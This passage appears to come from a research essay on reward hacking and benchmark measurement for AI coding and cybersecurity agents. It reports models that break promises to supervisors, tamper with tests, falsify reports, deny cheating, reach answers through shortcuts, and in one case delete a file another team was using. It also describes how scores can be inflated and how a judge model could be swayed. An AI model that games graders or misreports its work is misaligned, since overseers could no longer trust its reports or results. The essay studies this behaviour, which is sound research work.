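Højmark and colleagues first tested three harmless matters of coding style and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When two of those three were set against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, which should have widened every gap. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

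They then tested honesty with a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete the task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

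| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, close to its rate before it saw any documents. The difference therefore came mainly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which mostly stopped it from breaking promises. In another test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late checkpoint.

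This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its grader, but it comes from one run on mostly short programming tasks, and released models also receive safety training. In separate tests, two checkpoints from the run directed their actions at the grader at nearly the same rate, in 39% to 42% of transcripts, so the evidence doesn't show a similar rise in gaming itself.

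Training at another company, Anthropic, shows signs of the same trend. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward depended on the model taking the grader into account.

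Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned the reward. They measured how closely each model followed the grader's preferred way of writing loops before and after that training. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned more than just to edit them.

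### Strong models that seldom cheat

Evidence published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan suggests that more optimisation does not always lead to more gaming. If it did, the strongest models should be among those that cheat most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.

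InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test, says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. The rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, so high capability does not necessarily lead to a high rate of gaming.

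These results are consistent with the o3 experiment, because developers can train a model to avoid cheating as well as to score highly, and a released model's behaviour reflects both kinds of training. Readers also can't tell from Gray Swan's figures how much reinforcement learning each model received.

Some of the low rates could be due to models recognising that they are being tested for cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 took a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences to be a test, and submitted the code that users would want. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't train on them, but models could still recognise what the items are for.

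Other evaluators have found much more cheating in a strong model. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
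| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual method. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness.

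The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find the same model unusual in its cybersecurity tests, which The Decoder reports used 475 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. Differences that small could be chance, so these three versions show no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Models' methods of gaming can also change while the rate stays steady. MIRI concludes from recent evidence that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways.

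### Why the rates are not comparable

Evaluators count different acts, divide by different totals and give the agents different opportunities, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in AISI's tests and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's does not establish a fifteenfold improvement.

| Source | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Reading grader files, tampering, faked steps and similar exploits | Scored steps and chains of steps | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
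| Gray Swan | Cheating to complete an ordinary task | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% among the models named above |
| AISI, as reported by The Decoder | Shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions | Runs of cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% across five models |
| Transluce | Severe misreporting of success | Real coding sessions | Around 2% |

Transluce, an AI research laboratory, examined real coding sessions instead of staged tests. An agent that games a test and one that tells a user that broken code works are both claiming success they haven't earned. The two behaviours can occur separately, though, because an agent can cheat and report it honestly, or misreport its work without touching a test. Everyday requests may also offer few shortcuts, while evaluators often choose tasks for their difficulty or leave shortcuts available.

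The definition of cheating can be broad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent must free space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Thaman's rules target exploits of the evaluation, so careless damage of this kind would probably not count as cheating under them.

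A reported cheating rate can more than double when it is calculated as a share of passes instead of all attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. The other 15.4% of attempts passed with cheating, which is 37.1% of all passes.

An earlier audit of such tasks by the US standards institute, NIST, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs, according to Kouremetis. NIST says it counted cases in which an agent solved a task by finding the answer online. It found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Kouremetis tested different models and also counted agents that read secret strings from the evaluation's own files. The gap between 0.3% and 37.1% is therefore poor evidence that cheating rose over time.

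Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In Kouremetis's experiment, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more after such instructions. The environment can have a proportionally larger effect. With stricter checks and less access to files, the average exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Two evaluators could therefore get very different rates from the same model.

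Detection is also incomplete. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known shortcuts in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records each time an agent uses one. Every recorded hack is real, but the method misses cheating by any other route, so its rates are lower bounds. Asking the agents does not solve this, because models in AISI's experiments did not reliably admit to attempted cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

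## Does code that honestly passes the tests do what was wanted?

An agent can also earn a misleading pass without breaking any rule. Its fix can pass hidden tests and still be unusable to the people who asked for it.

### Loose tests and narrow tests

Suppose two agents repair the date parser that rejects 29 February. The hidden tests check that the parser accepts the date in 2024 and rejects it in 2023. They also import a function called `is_leap_year`, because the reference solution happens to define it.

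A test suite can pass wrong code and fail correct code. Suppose two agents work on a date parser, and the tests import a function named `is_leap_year`, a name the agents weren't given. Agent A happens to write a function with that name, which returns true for any year divisible by four. The parser now accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, but no test covers 1900, so the task counts as solved. Agent B makes the parser call the leap-year function in Python's standard library, which handles 1900 correctly. B's code contains nothing named `is_leap_year`, so the tests stop with an import error and the task counts as failed.

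Optimising against loose tests rewards code that handles the cases a test author is likely to think of, and gives no credit for handling the rest. If the tests are narrow, it rewards resemblance to the reference solution. A harness search might then add an instruction to put every rule in a separate function with a conventional name, and training might reinforce whatever the model remembers of the published fix, but neither change makes the parser more accurate.

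The two errors can also hide each other. Let c be the share of solutions that are correct, n the share of correct solutions that narrow tests reject, and l the share of wrong solutions that loose tests accept. The pass rate is then

$$P = c\,(1-n) + (1-c)\,l$$

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks correctly, and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 25% of wrong ones. The pass rate is then 54% + 10% = 64%. That is close to the true 60%, but about one in six passing solutions is wrong. An agent that solved every task correctly would score only 90%. An optimiser can exceed 90% only by fitting incidental details of the tests, such as function names.

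### Patches that deleted the feature

Researchers had trouble with tests that accept wrong code well before language models could program. Early automatic repair systems such as GenProg generated many candidate edits to a faulty program, ran the test suite on each and accepted one that passed. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) explains that a patch that passes every test is only "plausible", and that for years researchers counted such patches but seldom checked whether the program did what its developers intended.

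Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches did not pass the tests and had been accepted because the software that checked them contained errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. According to the paper's supplementary material, most of the accepted patches were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality.

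Deleting faulty code can pass a test suite because suites often check that a fault is gone without checking everything the code was supposed to do. Suppose a program crashes on certain images, and the test for the bug only requires that it not crash. Deleting the code that reads those images passes that test, and the whole suite passes if no other test needs the code.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many plausible patches as the earlier systems, and more correct ones. The number of passing patches was therefore very poor evidence that a system could repair programs. Besides removing features, accepted patches could introduce memory leaks and new security vulnerabilities, according to findings cited in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016).

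A language model usually fails less crudely than those systems because it reads the instruction, while they had only tests to satisfy.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often code from language models passes the tests but falls short of a project's standards. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project adopts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It also asked them not to object if a patch lacked tests of its own, which favoured the agents.

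The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. The merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate with this adjustment, and 34.9 points below it without. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

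METR's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Even at 54%, the adjusted gap would be about 15 points, so there is strong evidence of a gap, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also favours the humans, who can usually revise a patch after feedback, while the agents had only one attempt.

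The maintainers rejected some patches for style, but they also rejected patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and failed at their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

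If developers were optimising their models for tests and neglecting everything else, the gap between pass rates and merge rates should widen over time. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that the gap exists, but only weakly suggests that it is growing. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

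### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) deals with correct code that fails the tests, and with what models do to get around such failures, whereas METR's study mostly concerns code that passes when it shouldn't. OpenAI had released the benchmark in 2024 after three experts checked each task. For the new audit, it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

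They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for a task about diagrams drawn by the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the instruction. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that nobody had asked for. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the instruction described only one.

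At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, but 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected tasks that gave a strong model trouble. If agents could pass the flawed tasks only with inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

Models already know some of the fixes, because the projects and their fixes are public and end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`. The instruction did not clearly ask for it, but the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

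An agent that remembers a fix hasn't broken a rule during the test, but its pass is poor evidence that it could solve a new problem. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But OpenAI doesn't show that memory produced that rise, or say how many tasks each model remembered. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement therefore goes further than its evidence.

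METR found fewer wrong failures. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. But METR had not chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI had deliberately looked where failures were common. A test can also be too narrow without causing a wrong failure, if the patches it rejects are incorrect anyway.

### The repairs to Terminal-Bench

The faults in Terminal-Bench 2 also caused agents to fail tasks when they shouldn't have. According to the Terminal-Bench team, 28 tasks were repaired for version 2.1, of which nine had problems caused by changes in external software and eight had problems caused by tight resource limits. In the query-optimize task, the instructions specified PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different database system. An optimiser that could see the test output could have gained that point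 by telling the agent to use Spark SQL, which would have taught it to disregard the user's request.

AgentFlow's score of 84.3%, published before the repairs, corresponds to about 75 solved tasks. Only 61 tasks needed no repair, so at least 14 of the tasks it solved needed one. Those passes may still be legitimate, since an agent can sometimes finish within a limit that is too tight for other valid approaches.

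In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. Repairing the faults raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would be an identical order). The stable order is reassuring for anyone choosing among very different agents, but less so for a search, which often compares candidates a point or two apart. The repairs mostly turned failures into passes, so the rise in scores is no evidence about how many wrong passes remain.

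### Grading code for quality

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. A maintainer put more than 40 hours of work into each task. The maintainer writes a rubric in which some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies.

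The design addresses both test errors. To avoid rejecting correct code, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names and error messages in the agent's patch before they run. To catch wrong code, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately incorrect solution and uses the result to improve the criteria. Other checks cover more than the program's behaviour. They can limit which files a patch may change, and they run the agent's own tests on the original code. Those tests must fail there, because a test that passes before the fix cannot detect the bug.

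One task in a C++ project asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that all warnings should use. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used it only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had used the function, so a test of the output can't detect the shortcut. But if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer classed this problem as a blocker.

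Opus 4.8 had the best results on the first version, at 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A patch can behave perfectly and still get zero, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the code was broken. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer wrong passes than on SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% refers to wrong passes and wrong failures together.

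Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instruction mentions only one place. The reviewers found edge cases that the projects' developers had missed. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project merged.

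Three models have scores on both recent versions and on two versions of Terminal-Bench. The figures, in percent, come from FrontierCode 2.0 and from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 | 44.2 | 17.7 |

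SWE-2 scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but little more than half as much on FrontierCode 2.0, which applies quality criteria. Terminal-Bench 4 grades with hidden tests and separates the two models at least as clearly, so harder tasks, rather than the quality criteria, may explain much of the difference. FrontierCode 2.0 also changed its tasks and rubric together, so the lower scores don't measure the effect of the stricter rubric alone.

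Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, and SWE-2 scores 4.5 to 6.2 points higher than Kimi K3 in all four columns. The training therefore improved more than the test pass rate. But Cognition has a commercial interest in these figures and keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so outsiders can't inspect the rubrics.

### The case for tests

Tests are still the easiest objective signal to obtain. A search that tries 60 harnesses on 89 tasks produces 5,340 attempts, which maintainers would need 1,335 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Their verdicts would also be noisy, given that METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

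Test scores also carry some information about quality. In Cognition's comparison for SWE-2, the seven models rank similarly on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1, with a rank correlation of 0.82. METR also accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. This supports using a pass rate as a score, but not reading it as the share of work that people could use. A correlation across existing models also offers limited protection once a search selects for the score, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation showed with a correlation of 0.8.

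The patches rejected for code quality also have a fair defence, because METR asked its agents to resolve an issue and never asked for mergeable code. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. But this defence doesn't cover patches that failed to fix the issue, since the agents were told to fix it.

FrontierCode partly tests this defence, because its prompts include each project's rules for testing and style, and strong models still fail blockers. They are improving, though. The best score on the 100 hardest tasks rose from 34.3% in June 2026 to 54.6% by October, but the later score is from version 1.1, so the comparison is rough. A harness search could probably help by adding testing and style rules to the agent's prompt. But if the search's score counts only passed tests, it gives no credit for a rule that improves the code without passing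 another test.

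## How can the number of unique crashes rise without more bugs being found?

When an agent is scored on the number of distinct crashes it triggers, the score depends heavily on what counts as distinct. If a program copies text into a buffer without checking the length, any text that is too long can crash it, so this one bug can cause millions of inputs to crash the program. A useful count has to treat them all as one crash.

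### Grouping by path, by stack and by fix

Much of the research on this problem comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, groups crashes by the path that each input took through the code. It records this path as edges, which are jumps from one block of code to the next. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), AFL counts a crash as unique if its path includes an edge that no earlier crash's path included, or lacks an edge that every earlier crash's path included.

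Other tools compare the call stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. They turn the top few functions into a short label called a stack hash. AgentFlow's search on Chrome counted crash signatures, which combine those functions with the type of error.

The third method groups crashes by the fix that removes them. Someone repairs a bug and then reruns all the crashing inputs. The inputs that no longer crash the program are the ones that triggered that bug. This method comes closest to what developers mean by one bug, but it needs a fix, and the fix has to repair exactly one bug.

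### Five signatures from one bug, one signature from two

Suppose an image library has a function, `copy_field`, that copies text from a file into memory without checking its length. Five parsers call it, one each for PNG, GIF, TIFF, BMP and WebP files. An agent writes one malformed file in each format, and the sanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow (an access beyond a block of memory that the program had reserved) each time. With three functions per signature, the first two crashes look like this:

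- `heap-buffer-overflow | copy_field | parse_png | load_image`
- `heap-buffer-overflow | copy_field | parse_gif | load_image`

The other three differ in the same place, so the agent has five signatures. One added line in `copy_field` would remove them all.

The library also has a helper, `read_header`, with two separate mistakes. It doesn't check the image width given in the file, and elsewhere it doesn't check the number of colours. Either mistake makes it read past the end of a buffer, and the same functions call it in both cases, so both crashes have the signature `heap-buffer-overflow | read_header | open_file | load_image`. The count rises by only one, although the developers need to make two fixes.

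An agent A that crashes `copy_field` through all five parsers produces five signatures from one bug. An agent B that triggers each of the three bugs once produces only two signatures. An optimiser that compares signature counts keeps A.

Changing the length of the signature doesn't solve this. If the signature kept only the top function, A's five crashes would count as one, but B's two bugs in `read_header` would still share a signature. Adding line numbers would separate those two bugs but leave A's five signatures as they are. It could also make one bug count as several if it crashes on different lines.

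The stack can differ even when the program reaches the bug by the same route. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives an example from firmware, the software built into devices. One bug crashes the code that handles an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work. If the interrupt arrives slightly later, a different function is on the stack, so the same bug looks like a new crash.

### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

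In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues measured how far such counts exceed the number of bugs. They ran AFL and a variant, AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that turns compiler-generated C++ names back into readable ones. The fuzzers produced 57,142 crashing inputs. The tool's developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers could group the inputs by the change that stopped each crash. To find that change, they built 812 versions from the project's history and ran every input on each.

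They built every version with sanitizers, because a change can stop a crash by accident and leave the memory error in place. They also read each change that stopped a crash, and split one that combined five separate fixes.

| Grouping method | Groups | Groups per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Path (AFL's rule) | 57,044 | about 6,300 |
| Stack (top three functions) | 595 | 66 |
| Fix | 9 | 1 |

The figure for paths is higher than one run would report, because it combines many runs and AFL compares crashes only within a run. The figure for stacks counts each hash once across all runs, so the factor of 66 is more informative.

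The inflation varies so much between bugs that dividing a count by 66 would not correct it. One bug had 31,103 crashing inputs and 362 stack hashes, while another had 568 inputs and one hash. Three of the nine bugs accounted for 98% of the inputs, so the number of crashes mostly reflected how often a fuzzer triggered those three.

Stack hashing also hid bugs, because about 16% of the hashes matched more than one bug. One rare bug had only two crashing inputs, and both of their hashes also matched other bugs, so a count of unique hashes could have missed it.

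The comparison between the two fuzzers depended on the measure. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes by AFL's rule, and the difference was almost certainly not due to chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). A search that selected fuzzers by crash count would have strongly favoured AFLFast, despite weak evidence that it was better at finding bugs.

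These numbers come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. *GPTrace* (2025), which tested other programs, also found overcounting. Crashwalk, a tool based on stack hashing, counted the same bug more than once when its crashes had even slightly different stack traces. GPTrace instead uses a language model to turn stack traces and sanitizer reports into lists of numbers, then groups crashes whose lists are similar.

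### Planting known bugs

A benchmark doesn't need to group crashes if its designers know where the bugs are. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, put 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed back into current versions of seven open-source programs. They added a small check, called a canary, beside each bug. The canary records the bug as reached when the faulty code runs, and as triggered when the input also meets the condition for the error. In the image library, a canary in `copy_field` would record whether the text was longer than the buffer, whichever parser called the function. Agent A would get credit for one bug and agent B for three.

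The canaries must not help the fuzzer find bugs. If a canary were an ordinary if-statement, a fuzzer that looks for new paths would detect the extra branch and steer towards the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore wrote the canaries without branches. An AI agent that reads source code would still see the canaries unless someone removed them from its copy.

Magma's score leaves out crashes from bugs that have no canary, because Hazimeh and colleagues don't trust automatic grouping to sort them. They propose to study these crashes by hand and add the bugs to the benchmark, but until then new bugs don't count towards a fuzzer's score.

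In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and tried to reproduce eight of them. One was on MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. Its developers had used unique crashes to claim that it outperformed AFL, another fuzzer. Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes and found that MemLock had significantly more unique crashes but had triggered only three bugs, while AFL had triggered four.

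They suggest that MemLock may produce many "unique" crashes from the same cause because it favours inputs that make the call stack deeper. If so, the signal that guided the search also inflated the measure used to judge it, which can happen with optimised scores in general.

The number of entries in the CVE catalogue can also rise without more bugs being found. Six CVE numbers credited to MemLock refer to the same bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine. Schloegel and colleagues also checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and 26% were not yet public.

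### Crash signatures as an agent's score

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents by counting crash signatures. The benchmark has 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. The agent gets a project's source code and a fuzz driver, and has up to 100 turns and 30 minutes to write inputs that cause as many distinct crashes as possible. It can run the graded program only through a tool that takes one input at a time, so it can't simply fuzz the program.

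Each signature includes up to three function names, not counting functions that belong to the sanitizer, the fuzz driver or the system libraries. A model's score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c=1}^{77} \min(3, s_c)\, D_c$$

where s_c is the number of distinct signatures on challenge c, and D_c is a difficulty weight from 1 to 5. Each rule blocks some ways of inflating the score and leaves others open:

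| Rule | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated signature adds nothing | Many inputs that reach one bug through the same calls | Reaching one bug through different callers, or making it crash with different types of error |
| Three runs must give the same signature | Most crashes whose location varies at random | Reproducible duplicates, and unstable crashes that happen to agree three times |
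| Crashes inside the fuzz driver don't count | Faults in the test code | Crashes in the library that occur only because the driver misuses it |
| At most three signatures count per challenge | A large score from one bug with many signatures | Triple credit for one bug |

Sheng and colleagues document an unstable crash in the image software ImageMagick. Four functions called one another in a circle until the stack ran out of memory, and the functions at the top of the stack depended on where in the circle the program stopped. When an agent first submitted the file, all three runs gave the same signature and the crash counted as new. When it submitted the same file again, the signatures differed and the crash did not count. If such a crash is equally likely to give either of two signatures, all three runs will match a quarter of the time, so an agent that keeps resubmitting the file could eventually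 get credit for both signatures.

No rule checks whether two signatures share a cause. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can produce several signatures, and explain that tracing every crash by hand would be impractical. In the image library, the cap would reduce agent A's five signatures to three, but A would still beat agent B by three to two.

The benchmark's results give a sense of how much this could matter. The table adds the score each model would get if only one signature counted per challenge, calculated from the published counts.

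| Model | One signature per challenge | Official score (up to three) | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 114 | 196 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 156 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 58 | 65 |

The first column would be the fair score if every challenge contained just one bug, and the last column would be if every signature were a separate bug. The fair score is probably somewhere between them, and for Opus 4.8 the larger of the two is more than twice the smaller. The three models rank the same in all three columns, so the benchmark separates them well enough, but it would be much less reliable for choosing between two similar versions of one agent.

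About half of Sonnet 4.6's official score comes from second and third signatures, compared with 42% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet usually kept working until its turns ran out, while Opus stopped after a median of 51 turns. Sonnet outscored Opus on the easier challenges. Some of Sonnet's extra signatures may be new bugs and others new ways to trigger bugs it had already found, but the score counts both the same way.

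An optimiser could easily raise this score. The agent reads in its prompt that crashes at different places in the code count as separate vulnerabilities, and it receives a verdict of "new" or "duplicate" for each submission. Once it has found the missing check in `copy_field`, it can try the other parsers one by one and learn immediately which earn a point. A harness search could add a standing instruction to try every caller of a faulty function, and no rule forbids this. Sheng and colleagues tested the models in one fixed set-up, so their results don't show how much a search would raise the count.

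### Grading against a patched build

Other benchmarks require the agent to trigger one particular bug and use the developers' fix to check the answer. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent reads a description of a vulnerability and writes an input that must crash the program before the fix but not after it. Each task counts as one success, so an agent gains nothing extra by reaching the same bug through five parsers. Two bugs in one helper function are counted separately if they have separate fixes.

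The drawback is that valid discoveries can count as failures. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed a fixed version of a program. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version, and manual analysis traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues also found 18 cases in which the developers' fix was incomplete, so an agent could trigger the right bug and still fail. They later replaced the fixed versions in those tasks.

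The main argument for counting signatures is that the result doesn't depend on whether a developer's fix was correct and complete. Sheng and colleagues keep patched versions out of their grading for this reason. They had originally planned to ask for specific vulnerabilities, but changed the design because the models often found other defects.

Wang and colleagues also ran two models without a target, on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which yielded seven confirmed new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 caused 56, which yielded 22. Both models needed about two and a half crashes per vulnerability, so here the crash count was a good guide to which model found more vulnerabilities. But nobody had optimised either agent to raise the count, and the ratio could change if someone did.

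*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the errors of patch-based grading. Its 344 tasks come from the Linux kernel and two browser JavaScript engines, Chrome's V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. It runs each input on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the same version with the fix, and the latest one. A language model then reads the output from all three and judges whether the crash came from the target vulnerability.

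Testing the third, latest version helps when the fixed version still crashes for another reason. In one Linux task, the agent's input triggered the right memory error in the vulnerable version. The fixed version also crashed, because of a related bug that the fix did not cover, but the latest version handled the input safely. A rule based only on the first two versions would have rejected a correct answer.

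Lee and colleagues compared three ways of grading the same attempts, and established the correct results by manual review. These are the numbers of V8 tasks, out of 103, that each method counted as solved:

| Grading method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the vulnerable version | 58 | 42 |
| Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | 18 | 17 |
| Three versions and a language model | 49 | 23 |
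| Manual review | 49 | 23 |

Counting any crash nearly doubled Opus 4.6's score and raised GPT-5.5's by less than a fifth. The strict rule made the two models look equal, although GPT-5.5 had solved more than twice as many tasks. Across all models and targets, the strict rule rejected 204 of 464 correct results. CyberGym probably rejects a smaller share, because it requires only that no sanitizer reports a crash in the fixed version, while Lee and colleagues required that version to exit cleanly.

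Of the results the language model accepted, 99.1% were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of all correct results. This is strong evidence that the model can attribute crashes when agents are trying to solve the task. The evidence is weaker for an optimised agent, because the model also reads the code that the agent submits, and an optimiser might find text that sways the model's judgement.

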